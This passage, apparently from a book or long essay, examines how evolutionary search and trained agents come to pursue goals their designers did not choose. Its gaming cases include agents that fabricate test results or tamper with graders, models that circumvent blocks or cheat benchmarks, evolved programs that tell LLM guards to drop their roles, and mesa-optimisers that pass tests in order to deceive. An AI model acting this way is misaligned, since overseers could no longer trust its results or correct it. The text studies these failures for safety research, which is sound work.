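Evolved software doesn't raise the same problem, because it runs on an ordinary computer and somebody can state which symbols the voltages represent at every step. But they may still not know what those symbols are for. Hillis could have printed every number in his sorting program's memory without learning why it sorted. For controlling an evolved system, this lack of understanding matters more than how computing is defined.

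### The case for transparent methods

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning system to approve or reject mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the system is not given applicants' race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply, the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

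If the system is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, finding out why may be nearly impossible. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is much easier to inspect. So is a Bayesian network, which sets out how the probability of one fact depends on others. An auditor might find that the system uses addresses, and penalises people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that AI systems need to be transparent as well as powerful. Their argument has three steps:

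1. A system that takes over a social decision from people also takes on the obligations that go with it, such as being predictable and open to review.
2. To check whether it meets those obligations, people need to be able to find out how it decides.
3. Decision trees and Bayesian networks make this much easier than neural networks or evolved programs do, which is a reason to prefer them.

The third step compares decision trees, which are a form of program, with evolution, which is a way of finding programs, including decision trees. A small evolved tree would be easier to inspect than a hand-written one with ten thousand branches. The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres fits on one line. Still, a designer who wants readable programs has to restrict the search or reward simplicity, since a score based only on accuracy doesn't favour them.

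In the example, the test with ten applicants reveals the discrimination before anyone looks inside the system. Inspection is still useful because it could show the bank what caused the problem and how to fix it. But testing works here partly because the auditors already know what they are looking for. A general system will face situations that its designers never imagined. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that designers could not check its behaviour in every setting, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do. A lack of transparency is therefore a more serious problem for AGI than for a mortgage system.

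### Written systems that nobody fully understands

These contrasts may make hand-written software seem better understood and more deliberately designed than it is. Hillis co-founded the company that built the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors working at once. Large versions had a few hundred billion active parts, and he admits that even the designers did not really understand how the parts interacted. Turing said of much smaller machines that a programmer could get a clear picture of what a machine was doing only "with a struggle". Large programs also stay in use after their authors have forgotten how they work. Schulte and colleagues suggest that ordinary software has also undergone a kind of evolution, in which programmers copied and patched whatever worked and the rest failed in the market.

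No single person understands a large hand-written system. But in a well-maintained one, somebody can explain each part or look up what it is for, and the interfaces limit how far an engineer has to search for the cause of a fault. Nobody ever had this knowledge of the parts for a program evolved from random instructions. The advantage of hand-written software shrinks as documents go out of date and people leave, and it is smallest for faults caused by interactions between parts that no author may have considered. An old, badly documented program can be harder to understand than a small evolved one.

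The comparison also assumes that somebody could write an AGI by hand. Hillis once believed that engineers could build each piece of intelligence separately. He later decided that this was possible in principle but would take three hundred years, because ordinary engineering methods could not handle the complexity. If he is right, the system would be so large that its authors would lose much of the understanding that makes hand-written software easier to control. The usual advantages of hand-written code come from programs whose authors could work out what they wanted, and nobody has yet done that for general intelligence.

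### Readable evolved code

Evolution with a language model raises a different objection, because the code it produces often looks as if a person wrote it. Language models learned from human programs, and they usually divide code into functions and give variables meaningful names. People can often say what an edit did. In one run recorded by Pelleriti and colleagues, an edit replaced a 14-sided arrangement of points with two seven-sided ones, one inside the other. When people labelled 200 edits without seeing a language model's labels, their labels exactly matched the model's for 74.5% of the edits, even though most edits in the collection fell into more than one category.

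These programs also grew much less than classical ones often do. After a 100-step run, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program on the mathematical tasks, and about the same length on the programming contests. A person can read such a program and test an explanation of how it works. This is much harder with a neural network, because its billions of parameters have no names and each may contribute to many different behaviours.

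However, even readable evolved code may lack a reliable explanation for its details. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the number of numerical constants in the mathematical programs typically rose by 70%, about twice as fast as the programs' length. The only known reason that one of these constants is 0.37 instead of 0.4 may be that 0.37 scored better. A language model may add a comment explaining a line, but the program was kept for its score, even if the comment is wrong. Human programmers can also write misleading comments, but they will often remember the real reason if asked.

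Evolutionary search also produces more code than anyone can read. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments, reports that an AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The designers encouraged the system to draw pictures of each result so that users could see roughly what a program did without reading it. Reading only the winning program may be enough to use it, but understanding why the search settled on it may require studying its ancestors too.

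For AGI, the bigger limitation is that readable code may be only part of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved tools and procedures that any programmer could inspect, but a language model, which is a neural network, controlled how they were used. An engineer could read every line that evolution had changed and still be unable to predict what the agent would do, because most of its behavior depended on the model's parameters, which nobody had written and evolution had not changed.

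## When evolution satisfies the score and not the designer

Evolution selects for the score, whether or not the score measures what the designer wanted. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The evolved radio did this when it scored well as an oscillator by amplifying signals from nearby computers.

### Why a search finds the gaps

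A score checks only some cases and measures only some things, so a program can earn a perfect score without doing what the designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task, and a search finds simple programs sooner. Suppose each step of a program is one of 100 instructions. Random guessing would hit a particular three-step trick about once in a million tries, and a particular 12-step solution about once in 10²⁴. Selection narrows the difference by rewarding partial solutions, but once a trick earns a perfect score, nothing in the search favours the real solution over it.

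In an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, the solution that was easiest for evolution to find also happened to be a good one. They evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers with small corrections, which requires a delicate balance between the light sensors and the wheels. Many of their robots spun towards the light instead, because far more of the possible settings produce spinning. The spinning robots also coped better with high speeds and got stuck in corners less often.

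Testing more candidates also makes an exploit more likely to turn up. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a gap in the score. A programmer who writes a single program is very unlikely to do so by accident, but a search that tests 10,000 independent candidates has a 63% chance of finding the exploit at least once, and one that tests 30,000 has a 95% chance. Selection then copies the candidates that use it. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests to catch the mistakes that human programmers make.

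Hand-written programs also contain bugs that their tests miss. But when the score has a gap, selection filters thousands of faulty versions and keeps the ones whose faults the score can't detect, which programmers don't do when writing software by hand.

### Cases from digital evolution

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints. Sims wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which a fall turns into speed. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

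Peter Krcah built on this work and tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that had started closest to the ground rose. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before.

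GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them every candidate received full marks. When researchers limited the processor time that a program could use, GenProg produced programs that used no processor time because they slept forever.

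In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and the evolved controllers exploited a flaw in the simulator. A landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero. The evolved controllers created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which the score treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

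In a study of mutation by Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested.

Other cases arose because experts had left out requirements that seemed too obvious to state. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as earlier designs by the formal criteria, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but ended the collaboration after the next result broke a different physical law.

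### How strong this evidence is

These cases show that specification gaming occurs in many kinds of evolutionary search, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose runs went as planned had no reason to write in, and nobody counted those runs. Some of the 32 anecdotes describe legitimate solutions that surprised people, or resemblances to biology, rather than gaming.

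The published literature has the opposite bias, because papers usually report the final, successful experiment, after the researchers have corrected the score. Gaming is therefore probably more common in practice than in print. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution most often surprises researchers, likely, by selecting for something they did not intend. This is a judgment from long experience, and they suggest a survey to measure how often such surprises happen.

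The anecdotes are better evidence about causes, because the contributors had seen the behaviour themselves and, in most of the gaming cases, could identify the feature of the score or simulator that allowed it. Often they changed that feature and the behaviour disappeared.

### Sakana's fast kernels

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic of machine learning on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

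Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the kernels found that some exploited the way the evaluation code used memory to avoid the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana confirmed the flaw and acknowledged that evolutionary optimisation with language models can find ways to trick the system that checks its results.

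*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes a memory flaw in KernelBench, the standard set of kernel-writing tasks. The test ran a reference program to compute the right answer, then ran the new kernel. The new kernel's output went into the same memory, which still held the right answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output would pass. The fix was to run the new kernel first.

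In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana later measured how much such flaws matter. They ran a new evolutionary system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. On some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. On others, the outputs hardly varied between tests, so a kernel could pass without doing the full computation.

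The excluded tasks may have included some real gains, so the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 isn't an exact measure of gaming. But most of the apparent improvement came from tasks with faulty tests. The system also made real improvements on a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions, where its best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

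The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, produced an agent that gamed a measure of its own reliability. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the language model behind the agents sometimes wrote out results for software tests it had never run. They ran the system for 150 cycles to fix this problem, using a score that checked each agent's records for invented results. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored the full 2 by interfering with the way the score detected invented results, without solving the problem.

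Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* adds that the instructions had explicitly forbidden such interference. The researchers caught it because the system records every change an agent makes to its code. They had also hidden the checking code from the agents because they had found that agents gamed it more often when they could see it.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" when they ran AlphaEvolve on their 67 mathematical problems. One of these, from Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. The researchers looked for a counterexample, and their first evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. Tao (2025) recounts in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve quickly put many of the corners in almost the same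 place, so the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

The revised evaluator scaled every polygon to a greatest width of 1 and divided its error by the square of its shortest side. A polygon whose shortest side was 0.01 therefore had its error multiplied by 10,000. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner is the same distance from three others, which mathematicians already knew existed, but it found none with four.

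A score can also be narrower than the instructions. For a 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problem about covering an n-by-n grid with rectangular tiles, the prompt specified a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares. One resulting program satisfied the evaluator with optimal results for every perfect square, but was inconsistent for other sizes.

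Some of the evaluators contained a language model, which created new kinds of loopholes. In one game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to see its value at a point, or to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructions not to reveal it. The best programs asked questions that led the model to output the function despite its instructions. The researchers then restricted the model to answering yes or no. This stopped the leak, but its answers were often wrong, and the programs never became as reliable as the researchers had hoped.

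In another experiment, cheap language models played three guards in a logic puzzle about which door hid the largest prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a line of questioning that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Rewording them raised the average to $94. Later versions told the guards to abandon their roles and tell the truth, and the last version won $110 every time. AlphaEvolve's language model had proposed this approach during the run and described it as an attack on the simulation itself.

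This exploit arose differently from the older ones. Feldt's search had no information about numerical overflow and found it by trial and error. A language model can propose an exploit directly because it has learned from text how software and other language models fail. Better variation operators therefore make it easier to find both good solutions and ways to exploit the score.

### Do stronger models do this more?

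The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the main studies. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. The studies test language models, mostly on programming tasks and without evolutionary search. But these models can propose the changes in an evolutionary search, and their training also selected them by score.

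Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally gamed its tests more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the instructions, also found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, a set of long programming tasks, found that more capable models gamed the tests less. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up.

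Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Using a benchmark, Kunvar Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start gaming the score on harder versions. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model can solve more without gaming, so gaming would add less to its score, but people also give stronger models harder tasks.

Rogero makes a better case that gaming has become more sophisticated. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answers online and decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In June, Cursor used another model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's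 computer systems, which host AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

Less frequent gaming would also help an evolutionary search less than it helps someone who asks a model for a single program. If the rate fell from one candidate in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a single program would be a tenth as likely to contain an exploit. A search through 30,000 candidates would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and selection would then favour it.

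### Patching the score

Researchers closed many of these gaps soon after finding them. Once they changed the scores or ruled out certain behaviours, GenProg repaired the faulty programs, and Sims's creatures evolved many legitimate ways of moving. A search that exploits a flaw also reveals it, and Feldt's experience with the aircraft brake led him to propose using evolution to find bugs in software. His idea helped start a new branch of software engineering. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which announces a revised benchmark, thanks the outside teams, including Sakana's, whose work exposed weaknesses in the original.

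Systematic patching can greatly reduce exploits. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a tool that looks for exploits in benchmarks for AI agents. It found at least one major flaw in each of ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores without attempting the tasks. When the tool alternated between finding exploits and patching them, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% within three rounds, except on benchmarks whose basic design was at fault.

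Evolutionary searches can use similar defences. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes a self-improving search for fast kernels, ran additional checks on its record-setting kernels. Of those checked, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. But for a time, a fault in the scorer caused it to accept kernels that had run on too few test cases. The project could not replace testing with mathematical proof, because the best available proof tool covered only about 16% of the problems.

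Tao writes that designing an evaluator that AlphaEvolve cannot exploit takes considerable human effort. One problem was to find the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor. The evaluator counted only the parts of a sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. Checking the sofa's position only at separate moments would have let it pass through a wall between checks. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve came very close to the sofa that mathematicians have proved to be the largest.

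An exploit can be patched only if somebody notices it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes perfect scores that came from weak tests or faulty scoring, which AlphaEvolve's users could detect because the system displayed its results in a form they could analyse. Feldt became suspicious because the controllers were too good, and Krcah saw the trick by watching the creatures move. An exploit that raised a score by 5% and looked sensible might have gone unnoticed. Tests withheld from the search catch some of these exploits, as the private contest tests did for the programs in EvoTrace, but only if they don't have the same gap as the tests used in the search.

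Designers can also misread the failures they do see. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the software that checked the work of coding agents. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Twenty-four of the faults rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work. Wrong rejections are the bigger problem when grading a single program. An evolutionary search, however, can try other programs after a wrong rejection, while a single wrong acceptance may be enough to misdirect it.

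Some patches create a new loophole, as Krcah and Punch's physicists discovered. Others work only until a more capable system finds a way round them. Rogero reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain commands for accessing GitHub, a site that stores software, the agents tried other commands to get round the block. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered its models exploiting an internal system. It removed their access and fixed the vulnerabilities, but within days the models found another way to use the system. Instructions are not a dependable patch either. In tests that METR published in 2025, models gamed the task 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. Rogero concludes that making tests harder to exploit reduces gaming but usually can't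 prevent it entirely.

Patching works best when somebody can say exactly what a correct result is. For sorting, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Nobody can define correct conduct for a general intelligence that exactly, so its designers could not count the gaps that remained. Patching also requires failures to be harmless enough to learn from. Feldt could correct the simulator and start again because the only aircraft involved were simulated.

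## Why an evolved agent's goals can differ from its fitness function

An evolved agent can end up with a goal its designer never chose even when the score is correct. Contraception is the usual example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a desire for sex helped because sex led to children. With reliable contraceptives, many people now satisfy that desire while having few or no children. Similarly, a taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads people to soft drinks. A badly written score cannot explain these mismatches, since leaving descendants is what biological fitness means.

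A goal here is an outcome that an agent's behaviour keeps leading towards when circumstances change, whether or not the agent is aware of it. The general argument is:

1. Selection depends only on how candidates behave in the conditions where the designer tests them.
2. Agents with different goals can behave the same way in those conditions.
3. Which of these goals the winner has then depends on what the search finds first and can build most cheaply.
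4. So in new conditions, an evolved agent may competently pursue a goal that nobody chose.

With specification gaming, the failure occurs during the tests, as it did with Feldt's brake controllers. In the argument above, the agent does what the designer wanted in every test, and the problem appears only when something changes.

It is easy to see how different goals could look alike. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of training an agent to predict whether code is correct. Two such agents could agree on all the training code but disagree on code written to fool them. The claim about what a search finds first is harder to assess because it depends on the search. The conclusion is also only that an agent "may" pursue a goal nobody chose, so experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

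### Agents that inherit their goals

Evolution can set an agent's goals directly if the genotype encodes what the agent finds rewarding. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) built such agents to test whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. The agents lived in a simulated world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in.

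Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent perceived into a move, and the evaluation network turned it into a single number for how good the situation was. Agents inherited both networks, but only the action network changed with experience. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life and so served as the agent's innate goals. If E(t) is the evaluation at step t, the agent learned from the reward

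r = E(t) − E(t − 1)

An agent became more likely to repeat moves that raised its own evaluation and less likely to repeat those that lowered it. It received no external signal that eating was good. An agent whose evaluation network rated carnivores highly would learn to approach them and would probably leave few offspring.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced lasting populations more often than either did alone. They let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. Part of the explanation was an effect they called shielding, in which one well-adapted part of an agent hides defects in another part from selection. For example, an agent that avoids carnivores by instinct can carry a harmful goal that rarely affects its behavior.

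In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world on a 100-by-100 grid, because the original paper left out many settings. They also tried agents that used short lists of rules instead of neural networks. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps each time, and measured how long each population took to die out.

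| Source of the agents' behaviour | Neural networks: average survival (steps) | Rule lists: average survival (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

In this version, agents whose neural networks evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps on average. Adding evolution to learning helped, but only by 60 steps for the neural networks and 128 for the rule lists. The rule lists are more relevant to genetic programming. Each contained only two rules, and the agents' goals took the same form, so a person could in principle read what an agent valued.

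Selection also shapes some goals more tightly than others. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated animals whose births and deaths depended on energy evolved their own rewards for eating. The reward for normal food was stable, but when the world also contained poor and poisonous foods, the rewards for the less important foods tended to be unstable. A goal that makes little difference to survival can drift, and it might matter a great deal in a world where the food it concerns is abundant.

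### The best reward is often not the fitness measure

It may seem that the ideal innate goal would be fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this by separating two quantities that are easy to confuse. Fitness is what the researchers measure over an agent's whole life. Reward is the signal the agent learns from at each step. If h is the history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is its fitness, then the best reward function is

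r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Their first world was a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between agents but stayed fixed for an agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating left the agent fed for one step, and each fed step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average. The food and water were at least five moves apart, so the agent had to keep going back and forth.

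Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which each assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

| State of the agent | Fitness gained in the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Fitness is zero in both of the first two rows, but the reward function penalises thirst by 0.04. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst while hungry. But when being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank so often that it did not eat enough.

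A penalty for thirst helps because the agent has limited time and a simple way of learning. If it were rewarded only for fitness, it would have to discover that drinking, which earns nothing itself, makes a meal possible several moves later. The penalty gives it an immediate reason to drink. In *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, Guo notes more generally that a reward different from the task's own can help an agent overcome its computational limits. An agent with unlimited experience would need such help much less.

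The second world had two closed boxes that could hold food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped, and the box later closed again. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contained food only in the second half. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized opening a box less than ordinary hunger, at −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps learning to open empty boxes. When food appeared, they could eat at once, while agents with a reward based on fitness still had to learn how.

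Singh and colleagues compare this early behaviour to play and curiosity. The behaviour was useful only because food eventually came. Had food never come, the same reward would have kept the agents opening empty boxes all their lives, much as human appetites persist when they no longer lead to children.

In a less obvious example, the reward table for hunger and thirst gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty. This had little effect in the original world, where a thirsty agent could not eat, so the combination arose only if thirst returned just after a meal. But if thirsty agents could eat, the higher reward would give them a reason to stay thirsty, a preference that nobody chose and that the tests had barely constrained.

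### Evolving rewards with genetic programming

Singh and colleagues found their rewards without an evolutionary algorithm, by trying every combination of a limited set of values. Niekum used PushGP to evolve reward functions for the same world of food and water in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Each candidate was a program that took information about the agent and returned a reward. Niekum scored each candidate by letting agents learn from that reward in a range of environments and measuring their fitness.

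With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, because evolution could produce values between those the exhaustive search tested. Niekum then added the agent's position as two more inputs. The evolutionary search fell behind until about the tenth generation, then found slightly better rewards. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, slowed it relatively little.

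Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, write that searching for a reward function may be especially useful when agents face a variety of environments, when the environment changes, and when agents have short lives. In a bibliography of the field, William Langdon notes that their reported gains seem slight in an unchanging world but larger in changing ones and for short-lived agents. This fits the idea that an internal reward is mainly a shortcut for a learner with little time.

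In all these experiments, agents benefited from a reward that differed from fitness, and the researchers measured this benefit in the kinds of environments for which they had selected the reward. A better search for rewards will therefore not necessarily bring an agent's goals closer to the designer's. It may find more effective shortcuts that depend on features of the training environments which later change.

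### Mesa-optimisers

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. An outer search, such as evolution or gradient training, looks for a system that scores well. The system it finds is a mesa-optimiser if it also searches, by comparing possible actions or plans against an objective of its own. Humans are the standard example. Natural selection was the outer search, and it produced brains that make plans to get food, friendship or money.

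An outer search might favour a system that plans because planning can be compact. A chess program that looks ahead, such as Deep Blue, can be far shorter than a list of good moves for every position. The same applies to any varied task where a list of fixed responses would be too long. Selecting for more general abilities makes it more likely that the winning system plans.

Hubinger and colleagues divide the designer's problem into two parts. Outer alignment means giving the search the right objective, and inner alignment means ensuring that the system it finds has that objective too. An evolved agent can have a different goal even if the designer chose the right objective.

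The most troubling possibility is that a mesa-optimiser understands how people are selecting it. Such an agent could behave well during tests because failing them would stop it from reaching its own goal later. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) suggested that a dangerous AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish this agent from one that has the intended goal, because both would have reason to pass.

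There is little evidence that evolution on a computer produces mesa-optimisers. In the experiments on innate rewards, an outer search set the goals, but people had built the learning procedure that pursued them. To find both a planner and its objective, a search would need to produce much more complex programs than classical genetic programming has. An agent evolved around a language model could plan from the start, but that ability would come mainly from the model.

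### Goal misgeneralisation in trained networks

Even an agent that does not plan can have goals that differ from what its fitness function rewards. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes this from mesa-optimisation, where a learned optimiser has an objective of its own and may conceal it.

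Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022 with a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past obstacles as skilfully as before, but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The score had correctly rewarded getting the coin throughout training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, where developers give a system an imperfect substitute for the goal they intended.

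*Institutional AI* (2026) describes several similar results. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. In another game, agents used keys to open chests, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When researchers reversed the ratio, the agents collected all the keys, although they could use only half. A third agent learned to visit spheres in the right order by following a red expert. It later followed a red "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order, despite signs that it was losing points.

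These examples show that misgeneralisation happens, but researchers designed them to produce it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more systematically which goals agents acquire. They trained networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a small penalty for every other step. This training does not determine whether the agent should value red things, crosses or only red crosses.

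Brown and Young trained 108 agents, 12 with one target object and 96 with one target followed by another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. With 24 objects there were 276 possible pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing object A over object B was

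1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs that Brown and Young had left out of the calculation. The agents' training had never offered them a choice between two such objects, yet most of their choices fitted a consistent order of preference that nobody had specified.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and crosses influenced them most. Agents trained in two stages often kept valuing features of the first target even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and the new feature less, than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. This is good evidence that an agent's goal depends on what the search finds first.

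An agent's goal may be predictable even if nobody chose it. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history, and the model also worked on kinds of training that they had not used to build it. So far this has worked for small agents and coloured shapes, where researchers know in advance which features to consider.

All these agents learned by gradient training, so the results do not automatically apply to evolution. A fitness function that rewards reaching a red cross would still leave it ambiguous whether an agent is pursuing red things or crosses. But the preference for shape may not carry over, since it comes partly from the kind of network. In genetic programming, the available instructions would influence the preference instead. A program with an instruction for detecting red, but none for detecting a cross, would probably evolve to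 pursue red things.

Readable programs can also misgeneralise. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. The tree solved that exact layout, but anyone reading it could see that the agent had not learned to look for the goal.

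### Selection without a score

Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, had no fitness function, so an agent's goals could not differ from one. Ray wrote the first program, 80 instructions long. It measured its own length, reserved memory for an offspring and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The system gave each program some processor time, occasionally changed a bit at random, and deleted programs to make room, usually the oldest first.

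Shorter programs took less time to copy, so selection favoured them. A program of only 45 instructions soon appeared. It was too short to contain the copying routine, so it ran the routine in a neighbouring program, which Tierra's rules allowed. These parasites could not reproduce without hosts, so they became rarer when hosts did. Some hosts evolved resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared later. When a parasite used their code, they took over its processor time and made it copy them instead.

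Ray chose the instructions, the rules for sharing memory and the order in which programs died. He did not plan for parasites, and there was no fitness test to screen them out. A designer who doesn't use a fitness function can influence what evolves only through the rules of the simulated world.

Tierra is weaker evidence about goals. A 45-instruction parasite has no representation of copying itself as an aim, and it cannot find another way to copy itself when its host disappears. Boudry and Friederich argue that calling simple software selfish is only a figure of speech. They consider a system selfish in the ordinary sense if it understands its own situation and has its continued existence as an unconditional goal. Tierra shows that selection without a fitness score can favor programs that exploit one another, even if they have no such goal.

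### Would competition make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the definition of AGI discussed earlier, argued in 2023 that competition among AI developers will have a similar effect to competition in nature. The argument has these steps:

1. AI systems differ, some get copied more than others, and the copies resemble the originals, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or when others return favours.
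3. Those circumstances are unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than people.
4. Companies and governments under pressure from rivals will adopt the most effective systems and give them more and more autonomy.
5. So selfish AI systems will tend to spread.

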